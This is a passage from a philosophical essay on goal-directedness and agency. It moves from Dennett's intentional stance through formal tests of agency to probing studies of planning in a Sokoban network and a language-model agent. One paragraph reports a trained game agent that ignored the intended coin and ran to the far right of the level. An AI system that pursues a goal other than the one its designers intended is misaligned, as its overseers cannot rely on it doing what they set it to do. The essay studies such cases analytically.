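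Defending the intentional stance like this is risky, because if we can always invent beliefs and desires that make the wasp's behaviour rational, she is no better a candidate for it than the lectern. Dennett accepts that we can refute an interpretation by showing that its defenders need increasingly far-fetched stories, such as that a woman thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil. Teschner's explanation avoids this problem because we can test it by watching whether the wasp turns round inside.

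### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if one was intelligent and the other was not intelligent at all. The difference would lie in how they processed information.

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of a fixed length. Its programmers list everything a person could type first and write one sensible reply to each remark. They then list everything the person could type next and write a reply to each, continuing this way to the end of the conversation. The machine only finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, and from the intentional stance we would ascribe many beliefs to it, but the only intelligence involved seems to be the programmers'.

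Nobody could build this machine. If a person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and took 20 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes Dennett dismissing the machine as a "fantasy".

*True Believers* suggests a better reply. Dennett points out that even small increases in what a system can perceive or do tend to make its design vastly more complex. A brain is finite and fast, yet it can cope with an almost unlimited range of new situations, so it must represent the world in some compact way. So when the intentional stance successfully predicts the behavior of a system that could actually exist, that success is strong evidence about the system's internal structure.

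This is a good reply if we want to know which real things have beliefs. But Dennett also claims to say what believing is, and an imaginary machine can count against that kind of claim even if nobody could ever build it. In a third response, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, someone who judges only by behaviour could agree with Block that the machine lacks intelligence.

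Chess endgame tablebases are a small, real version of Block's machine. They are files that give the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that consults one plays those positions perfectly without looking ahead, and its opponent can still predict it best by assuming that it wants to win. Other computers did the search years earlier, working backwards from every possible checkmate. It would be strange to say that a chess program stops having goals when it starts using a tablebase, but I would not say that a program that only consults the tablebase is trying to win.

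### Does it depend on who is looking?

An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need the intentional stance. Dennett considers an objection by Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who understand us as well as the engineer understands the thermostat and could predict everything we do from physics alone. If being a believer depends on whether the stance is useful, we might be believers to one another but not to the Martians.

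Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagines a Martian who predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the same order with different movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. A Martian who didn't know this would miss a real pattern in human affairs.

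Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. She repeats that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate the car's movements at every junction. Without the concepts of belief and desire, the Martian would find the human's success miraculous.

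This answers most of the objection. Whether a short description fits the data does not depend on who is looking, even if only some observers can find it. Our inclination to use the stance also counts for little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's finding that people readily ascribe beliefs and desires even to moving shapes in an animation, but on Dennett's view this would matter only if it helped them predict how the shapes would move.

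Attributing beliefs still depends partly on the observer. Dennett describes two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Brown's interpretation need not be better overall, because it may fail to predict other things, such as what she orders in a restaurant. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really had.

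This means that it can be an objective fact that something has goals, even if there is not always a fact about exactly which goals it has. That seems acceptable for a torpedo, where it may not matter whether the goal is a ship or the ship's noise, but it is harder to accept for a person's intention to die.

### The demand for the right inner states

Realists about mental states think a pattern in behaviour is not enough to make a belief real. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. On this view, the imperfect pattern in people's behaviour comes from a more exact one in their heads, just as Dennett's spoiled frames came from a program with an exact rule.

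Dennett separates two claims. The first is that people's behaviour has a pattern that we can describe using beliefs and desires, which he thinks nobody can seriously doubt. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces this behaviour. In 1981 he expected some version of the second claim to prove correct, mainly because no one had thought of another way for a finite brain to do so much. But he denied that it had to be correct or that the first claim depended on it.

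Dennett's second set of frames shows that a pattern can appear without an instruction that specifies it. He scattered black dots most thickly around five positions in each row. A program then repeatedly picked a vertical strip three dots high and changed all three dots to the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp black bars emerged, although no instruction specified ten black dots followed by ten white ones. A brain might likewise produce orderly behaviour without containing anything like a sentence for each belief.

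In a 1977 review of a book by Fodor, Dennett mentioned a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was accurate and useful for predicting how the program would play, but no part of the program explicitly represented that thought. The tendency resulted from many other features working together.

The example favours Dennett, but it does not cover all goals. A typical chess program contains an instruction that gives checkmate the highest possible score, and reversing the sign of that score would make the program try to lose. No comparable instruction produces its habit of bringing the queen out early. A realist can therefore say that the program represents checkmate as a goal but merely tends to bring its queen out early. Both descriptions are useful to an opponent, but only the first helps a programmer find what to change.

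Dennett could accept this distinction and still disagree about what makes the score a representation. *True Believers* argues that an inner feature can represent something only through its role in regulating the behaviour of a system to which the intentional stance applies, so we find the believer first and then interpret its parts. Shepherd's conditions suggest the reverse, that we have to find a state that represents a goal before we can say an agent is exercising control.

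### What remains of Shepherd's conditions

The intentional stance weakens the content condition. Ascribing a goal to the system must help us predict its behavior, but no single state has to represent that goal. The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early would be enough to meet this weaker condition.

The intentional stance largely removes the causal condition, because it does not require a separate state that moves the system towards its goal. Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs without causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would understand it, and changing the sign's meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its colour. We can therefore test the effects of meaning by experiment. This is a weaker condition than Shepherd's, which requires a particular state to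 have its effect because its content sets out a way to proceed.

Even so, we can use the intentional stance to detect some of the accidents that the causal condition is meant to exclude. If we know that Davidson's climber wants to be rid of the other man and knows how, we may correctly predict that he will let go, but we learn little from one correct prediction. If the reliably frightened climber meant to let go on a count of three, we would predict a pause, and he would let go without one. Shepherd's success rates miss this failure. The stance would still not help us exclude a fright that happened to produce the right movement for whatever the climber intended.

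The intentional stance keeps the ownership condition, at least in form, because we ascribe the goal of winning to the whole chess computer and not to the part that compares scores. But the stance does not determine which whole to choose. Dennett lets scientists take out a "loan" by treating parts of a brain as if they read messages or gave commands, provided the scientists eventually explain those parts without assuming any intelligence. The muscles that widen your pupils are easy to explain this way, so saying that they want more light would add little. If some part of a person were as versatile as the improved thermostat, the intentional stance would give us no reason to deny that the part had goals of its own.

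## Software in a simulated grid and formal tests of agency

On Dennett's view, a system has goals if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had them. He doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be, or what they should be compared with. Computer scientists have tried to make the idea exact, usually with a program that moves through a small grid of squares towards a reward. The grid is artificial, but experimenters know all its rules, can run the program as often as they like and can change the effects of its moves.

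### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system's behaviour, as a device or as an agent. The system is a yellow triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons in fixed places, and it can move in four directions unless a wall is in the way. A device's move depends only on what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 possible situations, and a device is a rule that assigns a move to each. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a shortest route to it. Both kinds of system can make mistakes.

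The two explanations start with equal odds. If M_agent is the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the moves the triangle actually made, and M_device is the probability that the device hypotheses give to them, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on several paths. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

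| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
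| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon scores 6.85 points better as an agent, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of agency. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's behavior, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the list of hypotheses. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues added goal-switching agents to the list. Without them, the agent score was 92.1 and the device explanation would have won. Because the method compares only the agent and device explanations, it classifies the random triangle as a device with a probability of 92%, even though assigning each move a probability of one in four would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation.

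The word "device" also needs a narrow definition. If any computer program could count as a device, a program that plans a route to a balloon would be one, and describing an agent as a device would add only the length of the planning code to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would weaken this effect. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

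They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its description as a device, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its description as an agent, "keep the temperature close to the setting". They think the intentional stance suits the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, even when it runs without any search. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Dennett's stance led to the same verdict on the chess program that only consults a tablebase, and the same doubt applies here.

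### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy, or rule for choosing its actions, if its actions had affected the world differently. The paper argues against any test that looks only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

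Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and give the mouse enough trials to find out, the two figures swap and the mouse should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip the wrong way three quarters of the time. If both things change, it should go right again. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do just as well as a real one in the original grid, so the experimenters could tell them apart only by making such changes.

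The same method can distinguish an end from a means. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once getting the cheese no longer depends on where it is, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Its behaviour in normal conditions could not show this, so the method partly answers Taylor's complaint that we identify a torpedo's goal only by drawing on what we know about navies.

Kenton and colleagues support their procedure with a proof and worked examples, but no experiment on a real system. They prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions are for. Two of the assumptions are demanding. Experimenters must be able to alter every relevant causal link in a way the agent can learn about, and the agent must respond to each alteration in the best possible way, which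 real mice do not do.

A thermostat that has already been built fails the test. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same of most programs trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished program usually doesn't, because its policy is frozen once training ends.

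Hurley's rat, which keeps approaching the food even when that makes the experimenter withhold it, fails the test, as the thermostat does. This fits Heyes and Dickinson's view that the approach is not an intentional action, and the definition seems to reflect something that success rates don't measure. But much instinctive behaviour would also fail, because only evolution would adapt it.

The procedure is less helpful for identifying whose goal it has found. One common design for a learning program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. With a coarse model of the program, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues the reward. If the model includes the details of both parts, it finds two agents, an actor that tries to get high scores from the critic and a critic that tries to predict accurately. It makes the opposite mistake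 when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, and counts them as one agent. To use the procedure to supply Shepherd's ownership condition, someone would first have to decide which variables to include in the model.

### Measuring a goal in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms" in advance. They propose a graded measure that is closer to Dennett's account, in which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that goal.

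To use the measure, we first write the goal as a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. We then need to know what a system with that goal would do. Few systems are perfect, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could reach, and for each level they assume that the system behaves as randomly as it can while still reaching it. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option d is then

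π(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options)

The number β says how strongly the choice favours the goal. If β is zero, the choice is pure chance, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. We pick the β that best predicts what the system does, and compare that prediction with guessing. With n options, the measure is

average of [log₂ π(d) − log₂ (1/n)]

where the average is over the system's actual choices. For a series of decisions we add up the results. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are smaller by a factor of about 0.69.

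Suppose a program at a crossroads in its grid can go in four directions, and only one of them leads to a reward. Let U be 1 for that direction and 0 for the others. The formula gives the rewarded direction a probability of exp(β) / (exp(β) + 3). If the program takes that direction 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the best fit is exp(β) = 7, which reproduces its behaviour exactly. The measure is then

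0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1 + 2 = −0.36 − 1.00 + 2 = 0.64 bits

| Behaviour | Best β | Bits over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the rewarded direction | Infinite | 2 |
| Takes it 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 1.95 | 0.64 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Never takes it, the others a third of the time each | Minus infinity | 0.42 |

The measure counts only the regularity that the goal explains. If the program took the rewarded direction 70% of the time and the same wrong direction the remaining 30%, it would be much more predictable but would still score 0.64, because the reward doesn't explain why it prefers that wrong direction to the other two.

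The last row is odder because a program that avoids the reward also scores above zero. The goal still helps us predict what the program does. With only two options, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such behaviour a negative score, but they keep the score unsigned for simplicity.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The program starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between the two corners. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind blows it an extra square up. When they made the program move at random more often, its score for the true goal fell from 2.4 at a 10% chance of a random move to 0.2 at 50% and almost zero at 90%.

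In a second experiment the program always played perfectly, but the goal grew from one square to as many as four. The score fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because a larger target is easier to hit by luck, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. MacDermott and colleagues also used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the program's behavior. The score from this search stayed between 32 and 35. The program headed for the nearest squares of the larger target, so the goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal it was built for.

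This improves on the behavioural definitions of 1943 because it gives a reason to prefer one description of a goal to another, but it does not always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by standing on a certain square will seem to want to stand on that square. Kenton and colleagues could tell the difference by cutting the connection between the square and the cheese.

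*Measuring Goal-Directedness* does not discuss thermostats, but its measure can be applied to them. Suppose an on-off thermostat can turn the heat on or off at each reading, and U rewards bringing the room closer to 20°C. The thermostat always takes the better option, so it scores 1 bit per decision, the highest possible score. The thermostat that the electrician wired to an air conditioner always takes the worse option, and it also scores 1 bit. A high score therefore cannot show that a system is an agent in any sense that excludes thermostats. It shows that a goal is useful for predicting the system's behaviour in the conditions tested, and MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can change with the conditions.

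The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that behaves in a fixed way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because assuming that it wants to do exactly what it does predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as positions in the grid, but someone has to choose those variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the mouse might want this cheese or any cheese, now or later, for its own sake or to stave off hunger, and that each possibility needs a different set of variables. They add that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable with two mice, each trying to work out what the other will do.

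### If every system can count as an agent

The goal of doing exactly what one does is a problem for more than one measure. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any system, some goal and some set of beliefs will fit.

They describe a system only by its behaviour, meaning how likely each output is after each possible history. They then imagine an environment for it and a signal that marks success. The environment stands for what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, so it need not resemble the real one. The signal stands for what the system supposedly wants. If no other behaviour would give a better chance of at least one success in that imagined environment, we may consistently treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

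Every system passes because all behaviours are equally good in an environment where success is impossible, so any of them is optimal. A goal and a set of beliefs can make a system's behaviour the only optimal one if and only if the system never acts at random. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently ruins its chances of success. A thermostat, a doorstop and a chess computer can each be the unique best solution to some problem of this kind.

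Surprisingly, the beliefs we attribute to an ideal system should include the assumption that it has not succeeded yet. With that assumption, we can treat the system as updating its beliefs in the standard Bayesian way. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first move has a 90% chance of success, which leads to situation X, while failure leads to situation Y, and the system cannot tell which situation it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. Choosing A leaves the chance of at least one success at 90%, while choosing B raises it to 100%. The best policy is therefore to act as though Y were certain, even though X is nine times as likely. If a system has limited memory, we may not be able to treat it as a Bayesian updater even with this assumption.

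McGregor and colleagues want to make precise how even a thermostat can behave like an agent, and they stay neutral on whether true agency requires more. But in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues hoped to. If every fixed behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, then pursuing a goal optimally cannot be what sets agents apart.

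The objection works only if all goals are allowed. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, each a balloon to reach, and running in circles is not a good way for the triangle to reach any of them. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework has no way to rank interpretations, and call this a crucial missing component. Dennett refused to count the lectern as a believer because attributing to it a desire to stay put predicted nothing new, but the framework has no comparable way to exclude such cases. It also cannot distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, a difference that matters for explaining what people do, and especially how they go wrong.

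### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize from difficulties like these. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that applying any of the four requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle.

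Abel and colleagues conclude that agency exists only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices about a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and what counts as adaptation. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues said of their own procedure. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, so some further principle has to rule out such goals. A program that always goes left at a wall and right at a gap can be seen as adaptive because its output changes with its input, or as not adaptive because it follows one rule that never changes.

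Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined a frame mathematically nor proved their claim that agency depends on one. In physics, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the ground, but an exact rule converts one figure into the other, and once we choose a frame, there is only one correct answer. Abel and colleagues do not yet have such a rule for agency.

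Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, which also doesn't follow from the need to make one. Whether a thermostat adapts to a reversed heater depends on whether we count its designers as part of it, and we choose that boundary. But if the question is about only the box on the wall, the answer is no in any frame. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°C, and say that we could credit it with that goal. If it is broken like the heater that jammed at 2,000 W, the room will fall below 20°C on a colder day, showing that it doesn't have that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and hold that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all, because the measurement describes only how well a system fits someone's model. This too seems to confuse choosing the model with choosing how well the system fits it, but people choose only the model.

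### Goals that come from training

All these tests involve observing the program or interfering with it from outside. How the program came to behave as it does may also matter, as Dretske thought it did for the rat.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training strengthens whatever tends to lead to more reward. In supervised learning, the program is given many inputs paired with the correct outputs, and training brings its outputs closer to those. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that this is a difference between agents and non-agents.

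Butlin points out that both kinds of program satisfy Dretske's requirements, since both learn to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to. If a wall stands between the program and the reward, the program has to move away from the reward to get round it. No step away is good in itself, but training reinforces it because of where the program ends up several moves later. The program therefore comes to use the effects of its actions on what it will encounter next. Butlin thinks this gives its behaviour a goal, meaning a result that the behaviour has the function of bringing about.

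If that is right, the goal belongs to the program in a way that a set point does not belong to a thermostat. The designers chose the reward but not the steps, and they may not know what the program has learned to respond to. They may even be wrong about what it is pursuing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. They wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the far right.

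Soto and Sonnenschein, who think that the agency of machines belongs to the people who made them, could reply that a badly trained program has no more purposes of its own than a badly cut key does. A rat is a better comparison. An experimenter chooses what to reward the rat for, and the rat may learn something the experimenter did not intend, but nobody says that its hunger belongs to the experimenter. Soto and Sonnenschein would have a stronger reply if they pointed out that the rat is alive, but their argument would then depend on life rather than on who arranged the training.

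Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about the finished program. Butlin holds that training gave it a goal, which it keeps when training stops. Kenton and colleagues hold that a program that can no longer adapt to a change in what its actions do is not an agent, whatever its history. The five-minute man example raises a problem for Butlin, as it did for Dretske. A program with exactly the same contents, put together by chance, would take the same route round the wall without any training. It would be strange if only one of the two programs had a goal, and what they share is their present contents.

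### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. Playing well seems to need planning. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used only reinforcement learning to train a neural network that played well, even though it had no built-in way of looking ahead.

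Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first trained very simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the level, the classifiers could predict which side the player would next step onto it from and which direction the player would next push a box off it, often long before either happened. Together, these predictions map the route the network is going to take.

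Bush and colleagues then found that the map started out incomplete and improved as the network kept processing the same position. It grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until the two parts met. Extra processing time before the first move also helped the network solve more levels, as one would expect if it was using that time to work out a solution.

The final step matters most for Shepherd's conditions. A map of what the network will do could be a mere by-product, just as a person's muscle tension might reveal which way they are about to jump. To test this, Bush and colleagues directly altered the activity by adding the pattern for a different, longer route, and the network often took that route. If the map had been only a forecast of moves already settled elsewhere in the network, changing it should have made the forecast wrong without affecting the moves.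 Instead, the moves changed to fit the map, which is the direction of fit we expect from a plan.

This is better evidence for a plan-state than anything in the thermostat, the torpedo or *E. coli*. The state contains steps that depend on one another and can fail, and it moves the player because of which steps it contains. The goal element of Brand's triple is less certain. The map contains a route that ends with boxes on the marked squares, but Bush and colleagues did not find a separate part of it that marks this result as the route's goal. A network could conceivably learn to lay out good routes without representing why they were good. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice that suggests something similar, in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task regardless of the particular goal.

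Rajcic and Søgaard also report an experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But those networks only sorted points into two groups, which hardly counts as having a goal. The classifier also had to work across up to 1,000 different networks, whereas Bush and colleagues read the activity of a single network while it played. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Bush and colleagues' method can find goals.

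### What a general agent must contain

The Sokoban study concerns one network and one game. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that, for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain state opens a door 70% of the time, and we want to recover this figure from an agent that never reports it. We ask the agent to press the button ten times and let it choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 65%, so a good agent chooses that. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 62%, so the agent switches. From the point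 where it switches, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More presses make the estimate more precise, and repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on the earlier history.
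- The agent takes a goal as an input, does not choose at random, and achieves each goal in a large set with a probability close to the best possible.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It extends the result to agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. It states that the error in the original theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how many steps of reasoning the goals require. Goals that require a hundred times as many steps would therefore reduce the error to about a tenth.

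This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, whose "model" was only a list of the regulator's own responses. The model here consists of claims about the environment, which can be wrong, for example if the agent wrongly expects the door to open half the time. The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not apply to a thermostat, which can pursue only one kind of goal and never has to put steps in order. They also show that one cannot extract a useful model from an agent that is good only at immediate goals.

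The word "contain" still somewhat overstates the result. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that some inner state represents it. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every state would satisfy the assumptions, just as Block's imaginary machine could hold a conversation. Dennett's reply to Block also applies here. Any agent that could exist must store the information more compactly, and a model of the environment is the obvious way to do that.

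The theorem also assumes a goal without explaining it. Someone gives the agent each goal, much as a person sets a thermostat's dial. Turning the dial only moves a contact, and the rest of the thermostat works the same way at every setting, whereas an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions has to find different steps for different goals. If such an agent were holding the rope in Davidson's climber example, and its goal changed from letting go at once to letting go on the count of three, it would wait for the count before letting go.

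## AI agents built on language models

The programs in simulated grids pursued goals that somebody had built in, rewarded or picked from a fixed list. An AI agent built on a language model receives its goal as a sentence, such as "find out why this program crashes and fix it", and the goal can be almost anything.

### From a model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece in an enormous body of writing. They then train it on tasks, such as answering questions and writing code, and reinforce the behavior that led to good results. After that, the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed. By itself, the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

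Engineers turn the model into an agent by putting it in a loop:

1. Software gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can take, such as running a command or opening a web page.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the text so far and names another action, and so on until it declares the task finished or uses up its budget.

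The growing text serves as the agent's memory, and some agents also keep notes in files. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes systems that keep working this way for hours or days, and writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster contrasts such agents with a Kubernetes operator, which is software that keeps a group of computers in a specified state. Like a thermostat, the operator corrects departures from that state using steps a developer set in advance, whereas a language-model agent works out its steps after it receives the goal.

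Foster concedes that the model is still a fixed function while it runs. Kenton and colleagues similarly denied that most trained programs are agents, because a finished program can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But a language-model agent often can adapt. If the command for "left" starts moving the agent right, the result appears in the text, and the model can use it to choose the next action, even though its weights haven't changed.

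*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. A language-model agent meets this condition if its accumulated text counts as part of the rules, but not if only its weights do. The proposal is hard to apply even to simple devices. Kagan and colleagues put on-off thermostats in their lowest class and "bang bang" thermostats in the class above, although both terms refer to the same device.

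### Looking for a goal inside the model

To meet Shepherd's content condition, an agent needs a state of its own that represents the goal as something to bring about. The sentence that sets the agent's task represents a goal to the person who wrote it, as the number on a thermostat's dial does to the person who set it, but that isn't enough to meet the condition.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such states in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it a maze as text, with one symbol for each square, and told it to move to the goal square one step at a time. They recorded the activity in one of its middle layers and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from this activity what was in each square.

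The model seems to hold an approximate map of the maze. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It labelled the true goal square as "goal" between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, but it often gave nearby squares the same label. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in mazes fifteen squares wide.

A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using the activity from just after the model had finished reasoning, the best of these probes got the first move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Using the activity from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes were not consistently better, which suggests that the probes were decoding a plan already present in the model's activity rather than computing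 a route through the maze.

The decoded map's errors seem to match the model's. When the model made a move that was not the best one in the real maze, the move was the best one on the decoded map 58% of the time on average. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because in open space two of the four directions usually bring you closer to any given square. Many bad moves would therefore be the best ones even on a map with random errors.

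A map that marks the goal square also doesn't represent it as a place to go, since a spectator could have the same map. The decoded moves come closer to a plan-state because they are steps the model is about to take, but Arghal and colleagues did not find a part of the plan that marks its end as the plan's purpose. The same evidence is missing for the Sokoban network.

Arghal and colleagues also found that the model sometimes moved towards things the prompt had not set as goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. They suspect that the model had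 learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. That association could make the model move towards a key even if no state in the model represents the key as something to get.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's outputs could have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intentions lay behind them, and that such models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If they are right, the plans that agents write out in words have no literal meaning, though reading those plans might seem the simpler approach.

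The second premise is harder to defend for agents than for chatbots. An agent may write a plan, carry out the first steps, find that one has failed and rewrite the rest. This gives us some reason to ascribe an intention to it, while a single reply in a conversation does not. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions set by several theories of representation, including some that, like Dretske's, appeal to function. They are less confident that the models have stable dispositions to act.

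### Does behaviour follow the stated goal?

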